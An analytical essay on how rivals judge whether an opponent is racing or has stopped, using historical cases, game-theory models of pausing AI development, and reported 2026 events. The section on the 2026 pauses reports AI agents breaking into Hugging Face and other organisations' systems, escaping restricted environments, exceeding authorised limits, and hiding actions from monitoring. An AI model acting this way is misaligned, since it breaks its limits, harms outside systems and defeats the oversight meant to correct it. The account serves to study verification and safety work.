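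British intelligence had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a German scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he refused to accept this as final until somebody had explained away the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

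Both positions were reasonable. Suppose the odds that Germany had a serious programme were even at first, and that British intelligence had a 90% chance of noticing signs of one if it existed. Seeing no signs would lower the chance of a programme to 9%. That was low enough for the British to call a programme unlikely, but too high for Groves to risk losing the war over. Lowering the chance to 1% would have taken a search that was about 99% sure to find a programme if there was one.

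American leaders gradually became less worried. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies, captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining laboratories and scientists.

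The Manhattan Project continued partly because its purpose had changed from protecting against a German bomb to defeating Japan, which had no bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, and President Roosevelt had discussed using the bomb against Japan as early as June 1943. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, but none of his colleagues followed him. He later said that his reason for being there had disappeared.

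*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' mistaken fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That depends on whether the United States would have spent as much without the fear, which nobody can know. The fear was reasonable in 1939 and remained so in early 1942. By 1944 the Americans had much better evidence, but their decision to finish the bomb no longer depended on it.

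### What the Farm Hall recordings can show

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The prisoners apparently did not suspect this. When one wondered about hidden microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for such methods.

On 6 August 1945 the German physicists heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. The transcript in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) shows that they could hardly believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. This is strong evidence that they had not expected the Americans to succeed.

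Germany's decision in 1942 reflected its scientists' belief that nobody could build a bomb in time, not resignation. They did not think they were losing, so a spy who searched their offices for signs of defeat would have been looking for the wrong thing.

The recordings are much weaker evidence of why the Germans had failed. Soon after the news, Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, replied that he did not believe this, though he was thankful they had failed. Weizsäcker was talking three years after the decision, and Germany's defeat and guilt gave him good reason to prefer a flattering explanation. The physicists' astonishment at Hiroshima does not show why they failed, because they would have been astonished whether they had been unwilling or unable to build a bomb.

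Heisenberg's technical remarks are also ambiguous. That evening he greatly overestimated the amount of uranium a bomb needed, but about a week later he gave his colleagues a much more accurate figure. He may never have done the calculation carefully before, or he may have kept the answer to himself. The British transcribed only the passages they thought important, and most of these survive only in English translation.

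### Flyorov and the missing papers

American physicists began holding back papers on fission in 1940, and by 1942 the United States and Britain were working on a bomb. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that papers were missing. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and the Americans had not responded. According to a later Soviet account quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, this silence helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb programme existed.

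In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943 after intelligence confirmed the Western project.

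Flyorov's inference was strong because a whole field had stopped publishing. A single physicist might stop because of illness or a move to radar research. Suppose that ordinary war work had a 30% chance of stopping all fission papers, and a secret bomb programme had a 90% chance. The absence of papers would then be three times as likely with a programme as with ordinary war work alone. The ratio would be higher if physicists in other branches kept publishing, since radar work would have reduced their output too. But Flyorov could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got, or whether a bomb would work.

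Popular accounts give Georgy Flyorov too much of the credit. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* reports that Soviet spies had described the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* explains that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its scientists' time. The missing fission papers that Flyorov noticed could help answer that suspicion, because Britain and America would have had to stop their own physicists from publishing for years to fake the silence, which is much harder than planting a false report.

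Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 in response to both the scientists and the spies, according to a summary of a 1944 letter from Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director. He gave it the highest priority only after Hiroshima, so the early warning gained the Soviet Union a modest head start. American censors had kept their technical results secret, but removing the papers had revealed that there was something to hide.

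### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could in principle carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a similar rocket. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". But around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles while they developed a better one.

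The Americans could see the Soviet missile tests and hear Khrushchev's boasts. They also knew that he was cutting his army. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that an informed analyst would have taken such cuts as preparation for an all-out drive to acquire bombers and missiles. None of this was good evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had. The tests proved only that they could build an ICBM, and Khrushchev would have boasted whether he had four missiles or 400.

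The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records different agencies' forecasts from the year before. The table compares them with later estimates.

| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
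| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

*Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, as saying that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1961. The United States had about 40. On Ellsberg's figure, the CIA's forecast of the Soviet total was almost 40 times too high and the Air Force's was 50 times too high.

The correction took time and came mainly from photographs taken by the new Corona spy satellites. The joint estimate of June 1961 still gave 50 to 100 launchers, which officials soon decided was "probably too high", according to papers published by the US State Department. On 21 September the intelligence agencies issued a revised estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (US State Department, 1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas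 where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found only five confirmed or possible launch complexes.

A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. If the Soviets had 200 launchers in complexes of eight, they would have had 25 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of being in an area the Americans had covered, the chance of finding five or fewer was about 1 in 500. The British had also looked for factories in Germany and found nothing, but they could not say how much of the country they had searched.

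The Air Force nevertheless insisted on a higher figure, arguing that the Soviets must have deployed their first ICBM in substantial numbers because it had been available early and had performed well in tests. That evidence showed only that the Soviets could have deployed many missiles, not that they had. The Air Force also operated America's bombers and ICBMs, and a larger Soviet threat helped justify buying more of them.

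The photographs confirmed an earlier estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Khrushchev had exaggerated his ability to strike America, but NATO's European members faced a very large force.

Soviet intentions were harder to infer, because the small ICBM force was compatible with two different views. Ellsberg thought the Soviets had given up their only chance of a disarming first strike, and concluded that they were probably not trying to conquer the world. But according to the September estimate, Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable and were waiting for a better model.

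*Are you really in a race?* suggests that America's overestimate of Soviet missile numbers brought its own ICBM build-up forward by about five years. That estimate may be too high, because a better Soviet missile was due in late 1962 and would have given the Americans a reason to build more anyway. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength had backfired, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead.

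### The race to the Moon

The Soviet government approved a crewed Moon landing in August 1964, three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal. It aimed to land in 1967 or 1968. The plan depended on a giant rocket called the N1, which failed in all four of its test launches between February 1969 and November 1972. The second failure, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off, wrecked the launch pad. The Soviets suspended the programme in 1974 and formally ended it in 1976.

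American satellites photographed an enormous launch complex under construction in Kazakhstan and later the rocket itself. In a National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967, American analysts expected the Soviets to attempt a Moon landing in 1970 or 1971, and possibly as early as the second half of 1969. In April 1968 they moved the likely date to late 1971 or 1972 and judged that the Soviets did not intend to compete with Apollo's timetable. They were right that the Soviets would be late but wrong about their intentions, since Soviet leaders had ordered a landing ahead of the Americans.

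Ordinary people had only official statements and rumours to go by. James Webb, the head of NASA, spoke of a giant Soviet rocket, but sceptics suspected him of trying to protect his budget. After the American landing in July 1969, Soviet officials said their country had been concentrating on space stations. Many people in the West believed them, and on the fifth anniversary of the landing the broadcaster Walter Cronkite told viewers the Russians had never been in the race. The Soviet press admitted only in 1989 that the country had tried to land people on the Moon. That year, visiting American engineers also saw a Soviet lunar lander in Moscow.

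The Soviet Union's denial that it had been racing to the Moon was weak evidence, because a country that had lost the race had as much reason to deny it as one that had never entered. People believed the denial because the evidence against it was secret. The Soviets kept testing the N1 Moon rocket for more than three years after losing, so continued testing did not prove that they still hoped to land first. They may have wanted the rocket for longer lunar visits.

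American officials benefited from knowing more than the public about Soviet plans. Reports that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon probably contributed to NASA's decision to send Apollo 8 there in December 1968, though delays to the American lunar lander mattered more. The public argued for years about whether the Soviets had been racing to the Moon at all.

### America gives up biological weapons

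The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme after President Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969. It finished destroying its stocks in mid-1971 according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, or in 1971–72 according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons.

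The Soviets had some opportunity to check what the Americans had done. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The conversion had barely begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

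The American government had also undermined its own signal. The FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

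Some evidence suggests that Moscow believed the deception. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, who remembered KGB briefings claiming that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. In their 2012 history, they wrote that this false belief may have led to a large expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* adds that the book called the American operation "a horrendous mistake".

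But the briefings are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders thought, because leaders who knew that the American programme had ended would still have wanted their scientists to feel threatened. Soviet officials had also been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, and Central Committee documents from 1953 show that they knew the charges about the Korean War were fraudulent. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known about the American withdrawal but may not have passed the information on. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals win funding.

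Several people had other reasons to want a larger programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which the Soviet Union had fallen badly behind. He is supposed to have said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had colleagues who thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. A claim that the Americans were secretly racing ahead would have helped both men.

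Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the American disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Central Committee documents never mention it, but the ones he cites date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. His conclusion fits the book's remark about anthrax, since a false report could have increased production of one weapon without causing the whole programme. Most likely, some officers and scientists sincerely believed the Americans were cheating, while the programme's promoters found that belief useful but would have wanted the expansion anyway. The Soviet files from the time are still closed, so this explanation could be wrong.

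The Soviet programme eventually involved 40 to 50 facilities and could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western intelligence learned little about it until a leading Soviet scientist defected in 1989. The United States thought its own biological weapons had limited military use, so it lost little by giving them up, and doing so was weak evidence that it would also give up something valuable.

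### What the better judgements had in common

The better judgements relied on things that a programme could hardly do without. A German bomb would have required factories, and a large Soviet missile force would have required launch sites. British and American analysts worked out what they should see if such a programme existed, then looked for it. Flyorov, by contrast, suspected a programme because physicists were not publishing the papers they normally would have.

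The poorer judgements usually relied on what the rival could do, or on what the observer would have done in its place. Compton and the Air Force both reasoned this way. So did the Soviet officers who sincerely believed the Americans had moved their weapons work into universities and companies, which is close to how the Soviet government hid its own programme.

These methods work best when a programme is large and distinctive. The Soviets could not hide the N1 Moon rocket, but they could hide biological weapons work in institutes that also did civilian research. Frontier AI needs large sites, as the Moon programme did, but like those institutes, the same buildings can serve civilian or military purposes.

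A country can also lose good intelligence methods. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, credits Groves's intelligence organisation with collecting evidence from many sources and convincing leaders who deeply respected German science. After the war, the United States dismantled much of the organisation. Analysts then based their estimates of the Soviet bomb largely on the American and German experiences and judged 1953 the earliest probable date, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

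### What five cases can support

In three of the five cases, at least some important observers overestimated the rival. They feared a German bomb, a large Soviet missile force or a secret American biological programme, none of which existed. These cases do not establish that rivals usually overestimate each other.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often rivals overestimate one another. Even if they were a random sample of all technology races, three overestimates in five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. They are also not a random sample. They are famous because somebody made a dramatic mistake or a clever deduction, and all of them involved the United States.

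The share of overestimates depends on which cases are included. Adding the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, another American overestimate, would raise it to four in six. Adding instead the Soviet atomic bomb and the Soviet biological programme, both of which American intelligence underestimated, would lower it to three in seven. Underestimates are probably more common than the records suggest, because programmes that nobody has ever discovered cannot appear in any such list.

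The cases are more useful for showing what can happen. Germany's 1942 decision shows that a rival can stop without its enemies knowing for years, and the American renunciation of 1969 shows that a real and fairly public stop can fail to make a rival stop too. We cannot tell from these five cases how often either would happen between the United States and China.

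## What happens when one side stops and the other finds out late?

Germany was not trying to make the Allies scale back their bomb project when it scaled back its own, so it lost nothing when they failed to notice. But if a laboratory pauses because it wants its rivals to pause too, then until they find out, it loses ground to them and their work stays as dangerous as before.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem, starting from what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is permanent, but a firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it already has. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears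 once both have stopped.

### Where the firms stop if they can see each other

A firm that develops for a little longer raises its profits by some percentage but might lose everything. Continuing is worthwhile if the percentage gain is larger than the probability of disaster over the same time. As the technology advances, two equally advanced firms eventually reach a point where neither would gain by continuing, even if the other stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither will go beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, since the rival has no reason to continue alone.

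The firms also never stop before a monopolist would, provided that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits. Under that condition, the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. Fudenberg and Koh's July draft has the same two limits, but it describes the upper limit as the point where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop.

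In one example, each firm receives a share of a prize. The prize grows at rate β with the firm's own technology, and γ measures how strongly a lead increases the firm's share. The risk of disaster starts at λ₀ per unit of time and grows at rate κ. When the firms are level, a little more progress raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ/2. The ceiling is where the risk has grown to equal this gain:

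λ₀ × e^(κ × ceiling) = β + γ/2

ceiling = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀)

With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| | No rivalry (γ = 0) | Rivalry (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 2.5 × ln(1.5) ≈ 1.0 | 2.5 × ln(4) ≈ 3.5 |
| Chance of disaster if both firms stop there | 22% | 78% |

With γ at 1, a monopolist would stop at about 1.9, where the total chance of disaster is 44%. The firms could therefore stop anywhere between 1.9 and 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for similar values, both firms continue to the ceiling. If the firms see each other perfectly, the race has a limit, but disaster can still be likely before they reach it.

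### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, the detection lag. The firm then knows that its rival has stopped, but not when. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

In a simplified example, the firms have already reached the ceiling and the risk no longer grows. Each would like to stop if the other did. While either firm is developing, disaster arrives after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25% a year, and both firms discount the future at 10% a year. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

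| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| One stops and its rival never finds out | 0.74 (to the one that stops) |

A firm that stops first gets a payoff between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly its rival finds out. If the average lag is 15 years, stopping first and racing give the same payoff. If the lag is longer, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. There are still other equilibria in which both firms stop, but neither firm can bring one about by stopping alone.

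The limit is as long as 15 years because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race, so the firm should take even a 6% chance that its rival finds out before disaster strikes. If the firms discounted the future at 30% a year and disaster took 20 months on average, the limit would fall to 2.3 years. The 10% discount rate violates Fudenberg and Koh's condition for this example, that the rate should exceed the difference between the two profit rates, but all the values here are still finite.

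If each firm can learn quickly enough that the other has stopped, both stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. The second firm gains profits at the first's expense until it learns that the first has stopped. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Continued racing hurts both firms, and a firm gains little by waiting when the lag is short, so neither waits long. Fudenberg and Koh show that the distance the firms go beyond the ceiling, on average, shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

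### When a rival might never stop

Each firm might also doubt that the other would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. In AI, this could be a government convinced that losing the race would be worse than any accident.

Two willing firms can stop in either of two ways. They can agree on a date and both stop then, or one can stop first in the hope that the other will follow. An agreed date needs less trust if news is slow. With the original numbers and an average lag of two years, there are three zones of trust:

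| Chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium has both firms racing forever |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, since each firm would gain by stopping first |

Even in the highest zone, two willing firms could fail to stop, because each might wait too long for the other. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the chance of failure falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is willing are twice the odds at the zone's lower edge, the chance of failure is at most one in four.

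The percentages are low because disaster comes so quickly in the example that a firm has little to lose by stopping. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, both firms would race forever in every equilibrium unless each saw at least a 38% chance that its rival was willing. Real rivals might need even more trust if they considered the danger smaller.

One would expect faster news to make stopping easier. But suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

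| Average lag | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Stopping together is possible |
| 1 year | Every equilibrium has both firms racing forever |
| 3 months | Each firm would gain by stopping first if its rival raced on until it heard the news |

When firms agree to stop on a certain date, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes three years, waiting for it is so dangerous that a willing firm would rather keep the agreement. If it takes one year, waiting is safer, so firms wait and the agreement fails. But a year is still too long for a firm to risk stopping first when it is this unsure that its rival will follow. With a lag of three months, stopping first is worth the risk, although the probability that two willing firms race forever can still be as high as 60%.

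When trust is low, better monitoring could therefore do harm if it shortened the lag only partway. If each firm in the example instead saw a 50% chance that its rival was willing to stop, it would gain by stopping first at any of the three lags. Nobody has measured the lag or the level of trust for AI, so the example illustrates a possible side effect of monitoring, not a reason to avoid it.

### If nobody ever sees the stop

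In Bai's model of two companies testing a technology, neither company ever learns that the other has stopped. Each decides when to stop testing and either launch a product or quit. Bai calls this a strategic Wald problem, after the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied when to stop collecting evidence and make a decision.

A company that quits in secret can't influence its rival by quitting. Each company must act on what it expects the other to do. Since the other may be about to launch, each has a reason to launch before it knows whether the technology works. If both are pessimistic about the technology, there can be an equilibrium in which one quits immediately and the other goes on testing. In AI, a secret pause therefore does nothing to calm a rival, even if the laboratory that pauses is sincere.

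Silence is also hard to interpret in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, where firms cannot see each other quit. A firm that solves the first stage of a project early publishes the solution and collects the reward. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because it expects its rival to give up soon and leave it as the only firm in the race. A firm that goes long enough without success quits. So late in the race, a silent firm may have quit or may be ahead.

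### Pausing when a firm can start again

Laboratories can resume training after a pause, but the model in *Racing to Ruin* doesn't allow this. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race or pace, where pacing means developing only as fast as safety research advances.

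The threat of a renewed race can keep both firms pacing. If one speeds up, the other does too, and both lose the safe profits. The threat works only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Being able to restart helps here because it lets a firm punish a rival that cheats.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that outsiders see a firm's technology only when the firm deploys it. During the lag between development and deployment, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps afterwards. The equations give the longest lag that pacing can survive. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development and firms discount the future at 40% a year. Suppose also that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 60% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 30%.

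| Yearly rate of disaster while technology is ahead of safety | Longest deployment lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | None |
| 16% | About 3 months |
| 20% | About 18 months |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

Even where pacing can hold, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, so the firms still have to settle on pacing, the better of the two. American laboratories keep their best models in-house for months, and that delay could be enough to rule out pacing near the bottom of this range of risks. In this model, unlike in the example with "crazy" rivals, a shorter lag never hurts, because neither firm doubts that the other would respond sensibly.

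In the model, a hidden system does no damage until its developer deploys it. That assumption failed in 2026, when OpenAI agents from an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

### The pauses of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that, by July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if each company would rather race even when the others stop. If the companies already think the danger is as great as at the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*, each would stop if it knew the others would, so it matters how quickly each learns that another has stopped.

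Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. In September the company paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

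The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it was training again. If outsiders had not heard this earlier, a rival that had paused in response would have stayed paused for 22 days after OpenAI restarted, twice as long as OpenAI's own pause. A rival that wants to match a pause therefore needs to learn promptly of both the stop and the restart.

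OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, said in August that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

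| Event | Could a rival check it? | Could the company reverse it? | Restraint, or not ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause after the break-in | No known way | Yes | Mainly a security repair |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | No known way | Yes, and it did | Mainly a security repair |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Only that the model was not on sale | Yes | Both |
| Anthropic's partial pause | Only the halt to outside evaluations, through the evaluators | Yes | Mainly a security repair |

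None of these decisions is strong evidence that a company would join a mutual pause. A developer whose agents keep escaping has to fix the problem even if it is determined to win. Suppose 90% of restrained developers and 60% of aggressive ones would pause in this situation. The pause would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so an observer who started at even odds should put the chance that the developer is restrained at 60%. OpenAI would have given much better evidence if it had kept the pause going after fixing the flaws and offered to extend it for as long as its rivals also stopped.

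The shelved release is even harder to interpret. A model that ignores its limits is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so a cautious company and a purely commercial one might both hold it back. OpenAI could also keep using the model internally. Shelving it would then protect the public but lengthen the deployment lag, and competitors would know less about what OpenAI could do.

### Outside evaluators as a source of news

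In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes him as calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes the same argument, because rivals learn sooner what a company can do when evaluators report on its internal models.

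Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much. The team normally has no access to customer data, protected legal communications or the design of the models.

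These are good terms for a report on safety, but a rival that wants to verify a pause needs to know how much computing power Anthropic is using for training, and Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly. It could solve this by agreeing in advance that METR may publish a single statement, for example that no training run above a certain size has taken place since a certain date. The statement would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

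The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

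SE Gyges' criticism is strongest if METR is supposed to restrain Anthropic as a regulator would, but reporting a restart is a more modest task. Six people with access to internal tools would probably notice a large training run, and METR's reputation would suffer badly if it hid one. Anthropic can end the arrangement, but doing so during a pause would give rivals good reason to suspect that the pause was over. Rivals would learn much less if Anthropic kept the evaluators but quietly narrowed their access.

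OpenAI has also promised to give outside evaluators access, according to Tom's Guide. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had already examined its internal systems in a pilot review. Their findings included a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that the review took place earlier in 2026 and that they disclosed these findings on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If evaluators took as long to report the end of a pause, they would shorten the detection lag much less than Amodei hopes.

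### Verifying a stop between states

Washington and Beijing would have a harder time confirming that the other had stopped, because neither would trust evaluators the other side had chosen. Each would also need to know what a stop looks like from outside. A developer that stops training still has to run its existing models for customers, so its data centres might use nearly as much electricity as before. In reinforcement learning, a model practises by producing huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers.

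| Measure | What it could show | How mature it was in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large new sites and roughly how much power they use | In use, but poor at telling training from other work |
| Spies, defectors and intercepted messages | Sometimes the decision to stop or restart | In use, but slow and open to deception |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Whether large training runs are taking place | Just beginning, at American companies that invite them |
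| Chip registers and inspections of declared sites | Whether known chips are where they should be | Proposed for AI, with precedents in nuclear arms control |
| Hardware that records what chips compute | Whether they have carried out a large training run | Research, with no system that both governments accept |

A state can use most of the mature measures without its rival's consent, but they are better for detecting construction than for detecting a halt. Inspections or recording hardware could cut the lag to weeks or days, but both sides would first have to agree to them and then trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. They would also need a way to search for undeclared data centres.

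People who want a slowdown do not claim that these tools are ready. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the petition, which had more than 1,300 signatures by September, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools.

Until those tools exist, the two governments could start with a limited stop that they can already partly check, such as a freeze on building data centres above a certain size. Satellites could detect a large breach within months, because construction is slow and hard to hide. But either side could still train more capable models on the chips it already has. The freeze would also favour the United States, which has far more chips, so Beijing would probably want something in return.

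## Where do the game models fail?

The models of pausing produce exact results, such as the 17% level of trust above which racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These results hold only if the players know each other's payoffs, start from the same beliefs, expect the same equilibrium and draw the right conclusions from what they see. Real governments and laboratories don't fully meet any of these conditions.

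A game model may predict wrongly because the modeller misjudged what the players want and so solved the wrong game. It may also predict wrongly when the payoffs are right, because each player misjudges what the other will do and they never reach an equilibrium. Better estimates of the payoffs would fix only the first problem.

### One game with two outcomes

Suppose a laboratory can invite foreign inspectors into its data centres. A rival then either trusts it and slows down, or distrusts it and races. Being trusted adds 10 to the laboratory's payoff, whether it is restrained or aggressive. Inspections reduce a restrained laboratory's payoff by 4 through disruption and leaked secrets, but they reduce an aggressive one's by 14 because they would expose its hidden project.

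| | If the rival trusts it | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained laboratory invites inspectors | 6 | −4 |
| Aggressive laboratory invites inspectors | −4 | −14 |
| Either type doesn't invite them | 10 | 0 |

The rival wants to trust the laboratory only if it is at least 50% likely to be restrained, and initially puts that probability at 40%. In one equilibrium, called a separating equilibrium, restrained laboratories invite inspectors, aggressive ones don't, and the rival trusts only those that do.

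The same game also has a pooling equilibrium in which nobody invites inspectors and the rival always races. The rival would regard an invitation as a trick, so a restrained laboratory that sent one would lose 4. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out this suspicion, because no invitation is ever sent in this equilibrium.

The separating and pooling outcomes are both Nash equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players expect. If a restrained laboratory expects the separating outcome and its rival expects the pooling one, the laboratory invites inspectors and the rival races anyway. Each has responded sensibly to what it expected, but the result is not an equilibrium. The stag hunt also has two equilibria, and Aumann doubted that talk alone could move players to the better one.

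People often come to share expectations through practice, as drivers do about which side of the road to use. The United States and the Soviet Union had decades of crises and treaties to learn how the other interpreted its signals. Rivals in AI have had only a few years, and the competition may change too quickly for old lessons to apply.

### What the intuitive criterion adds

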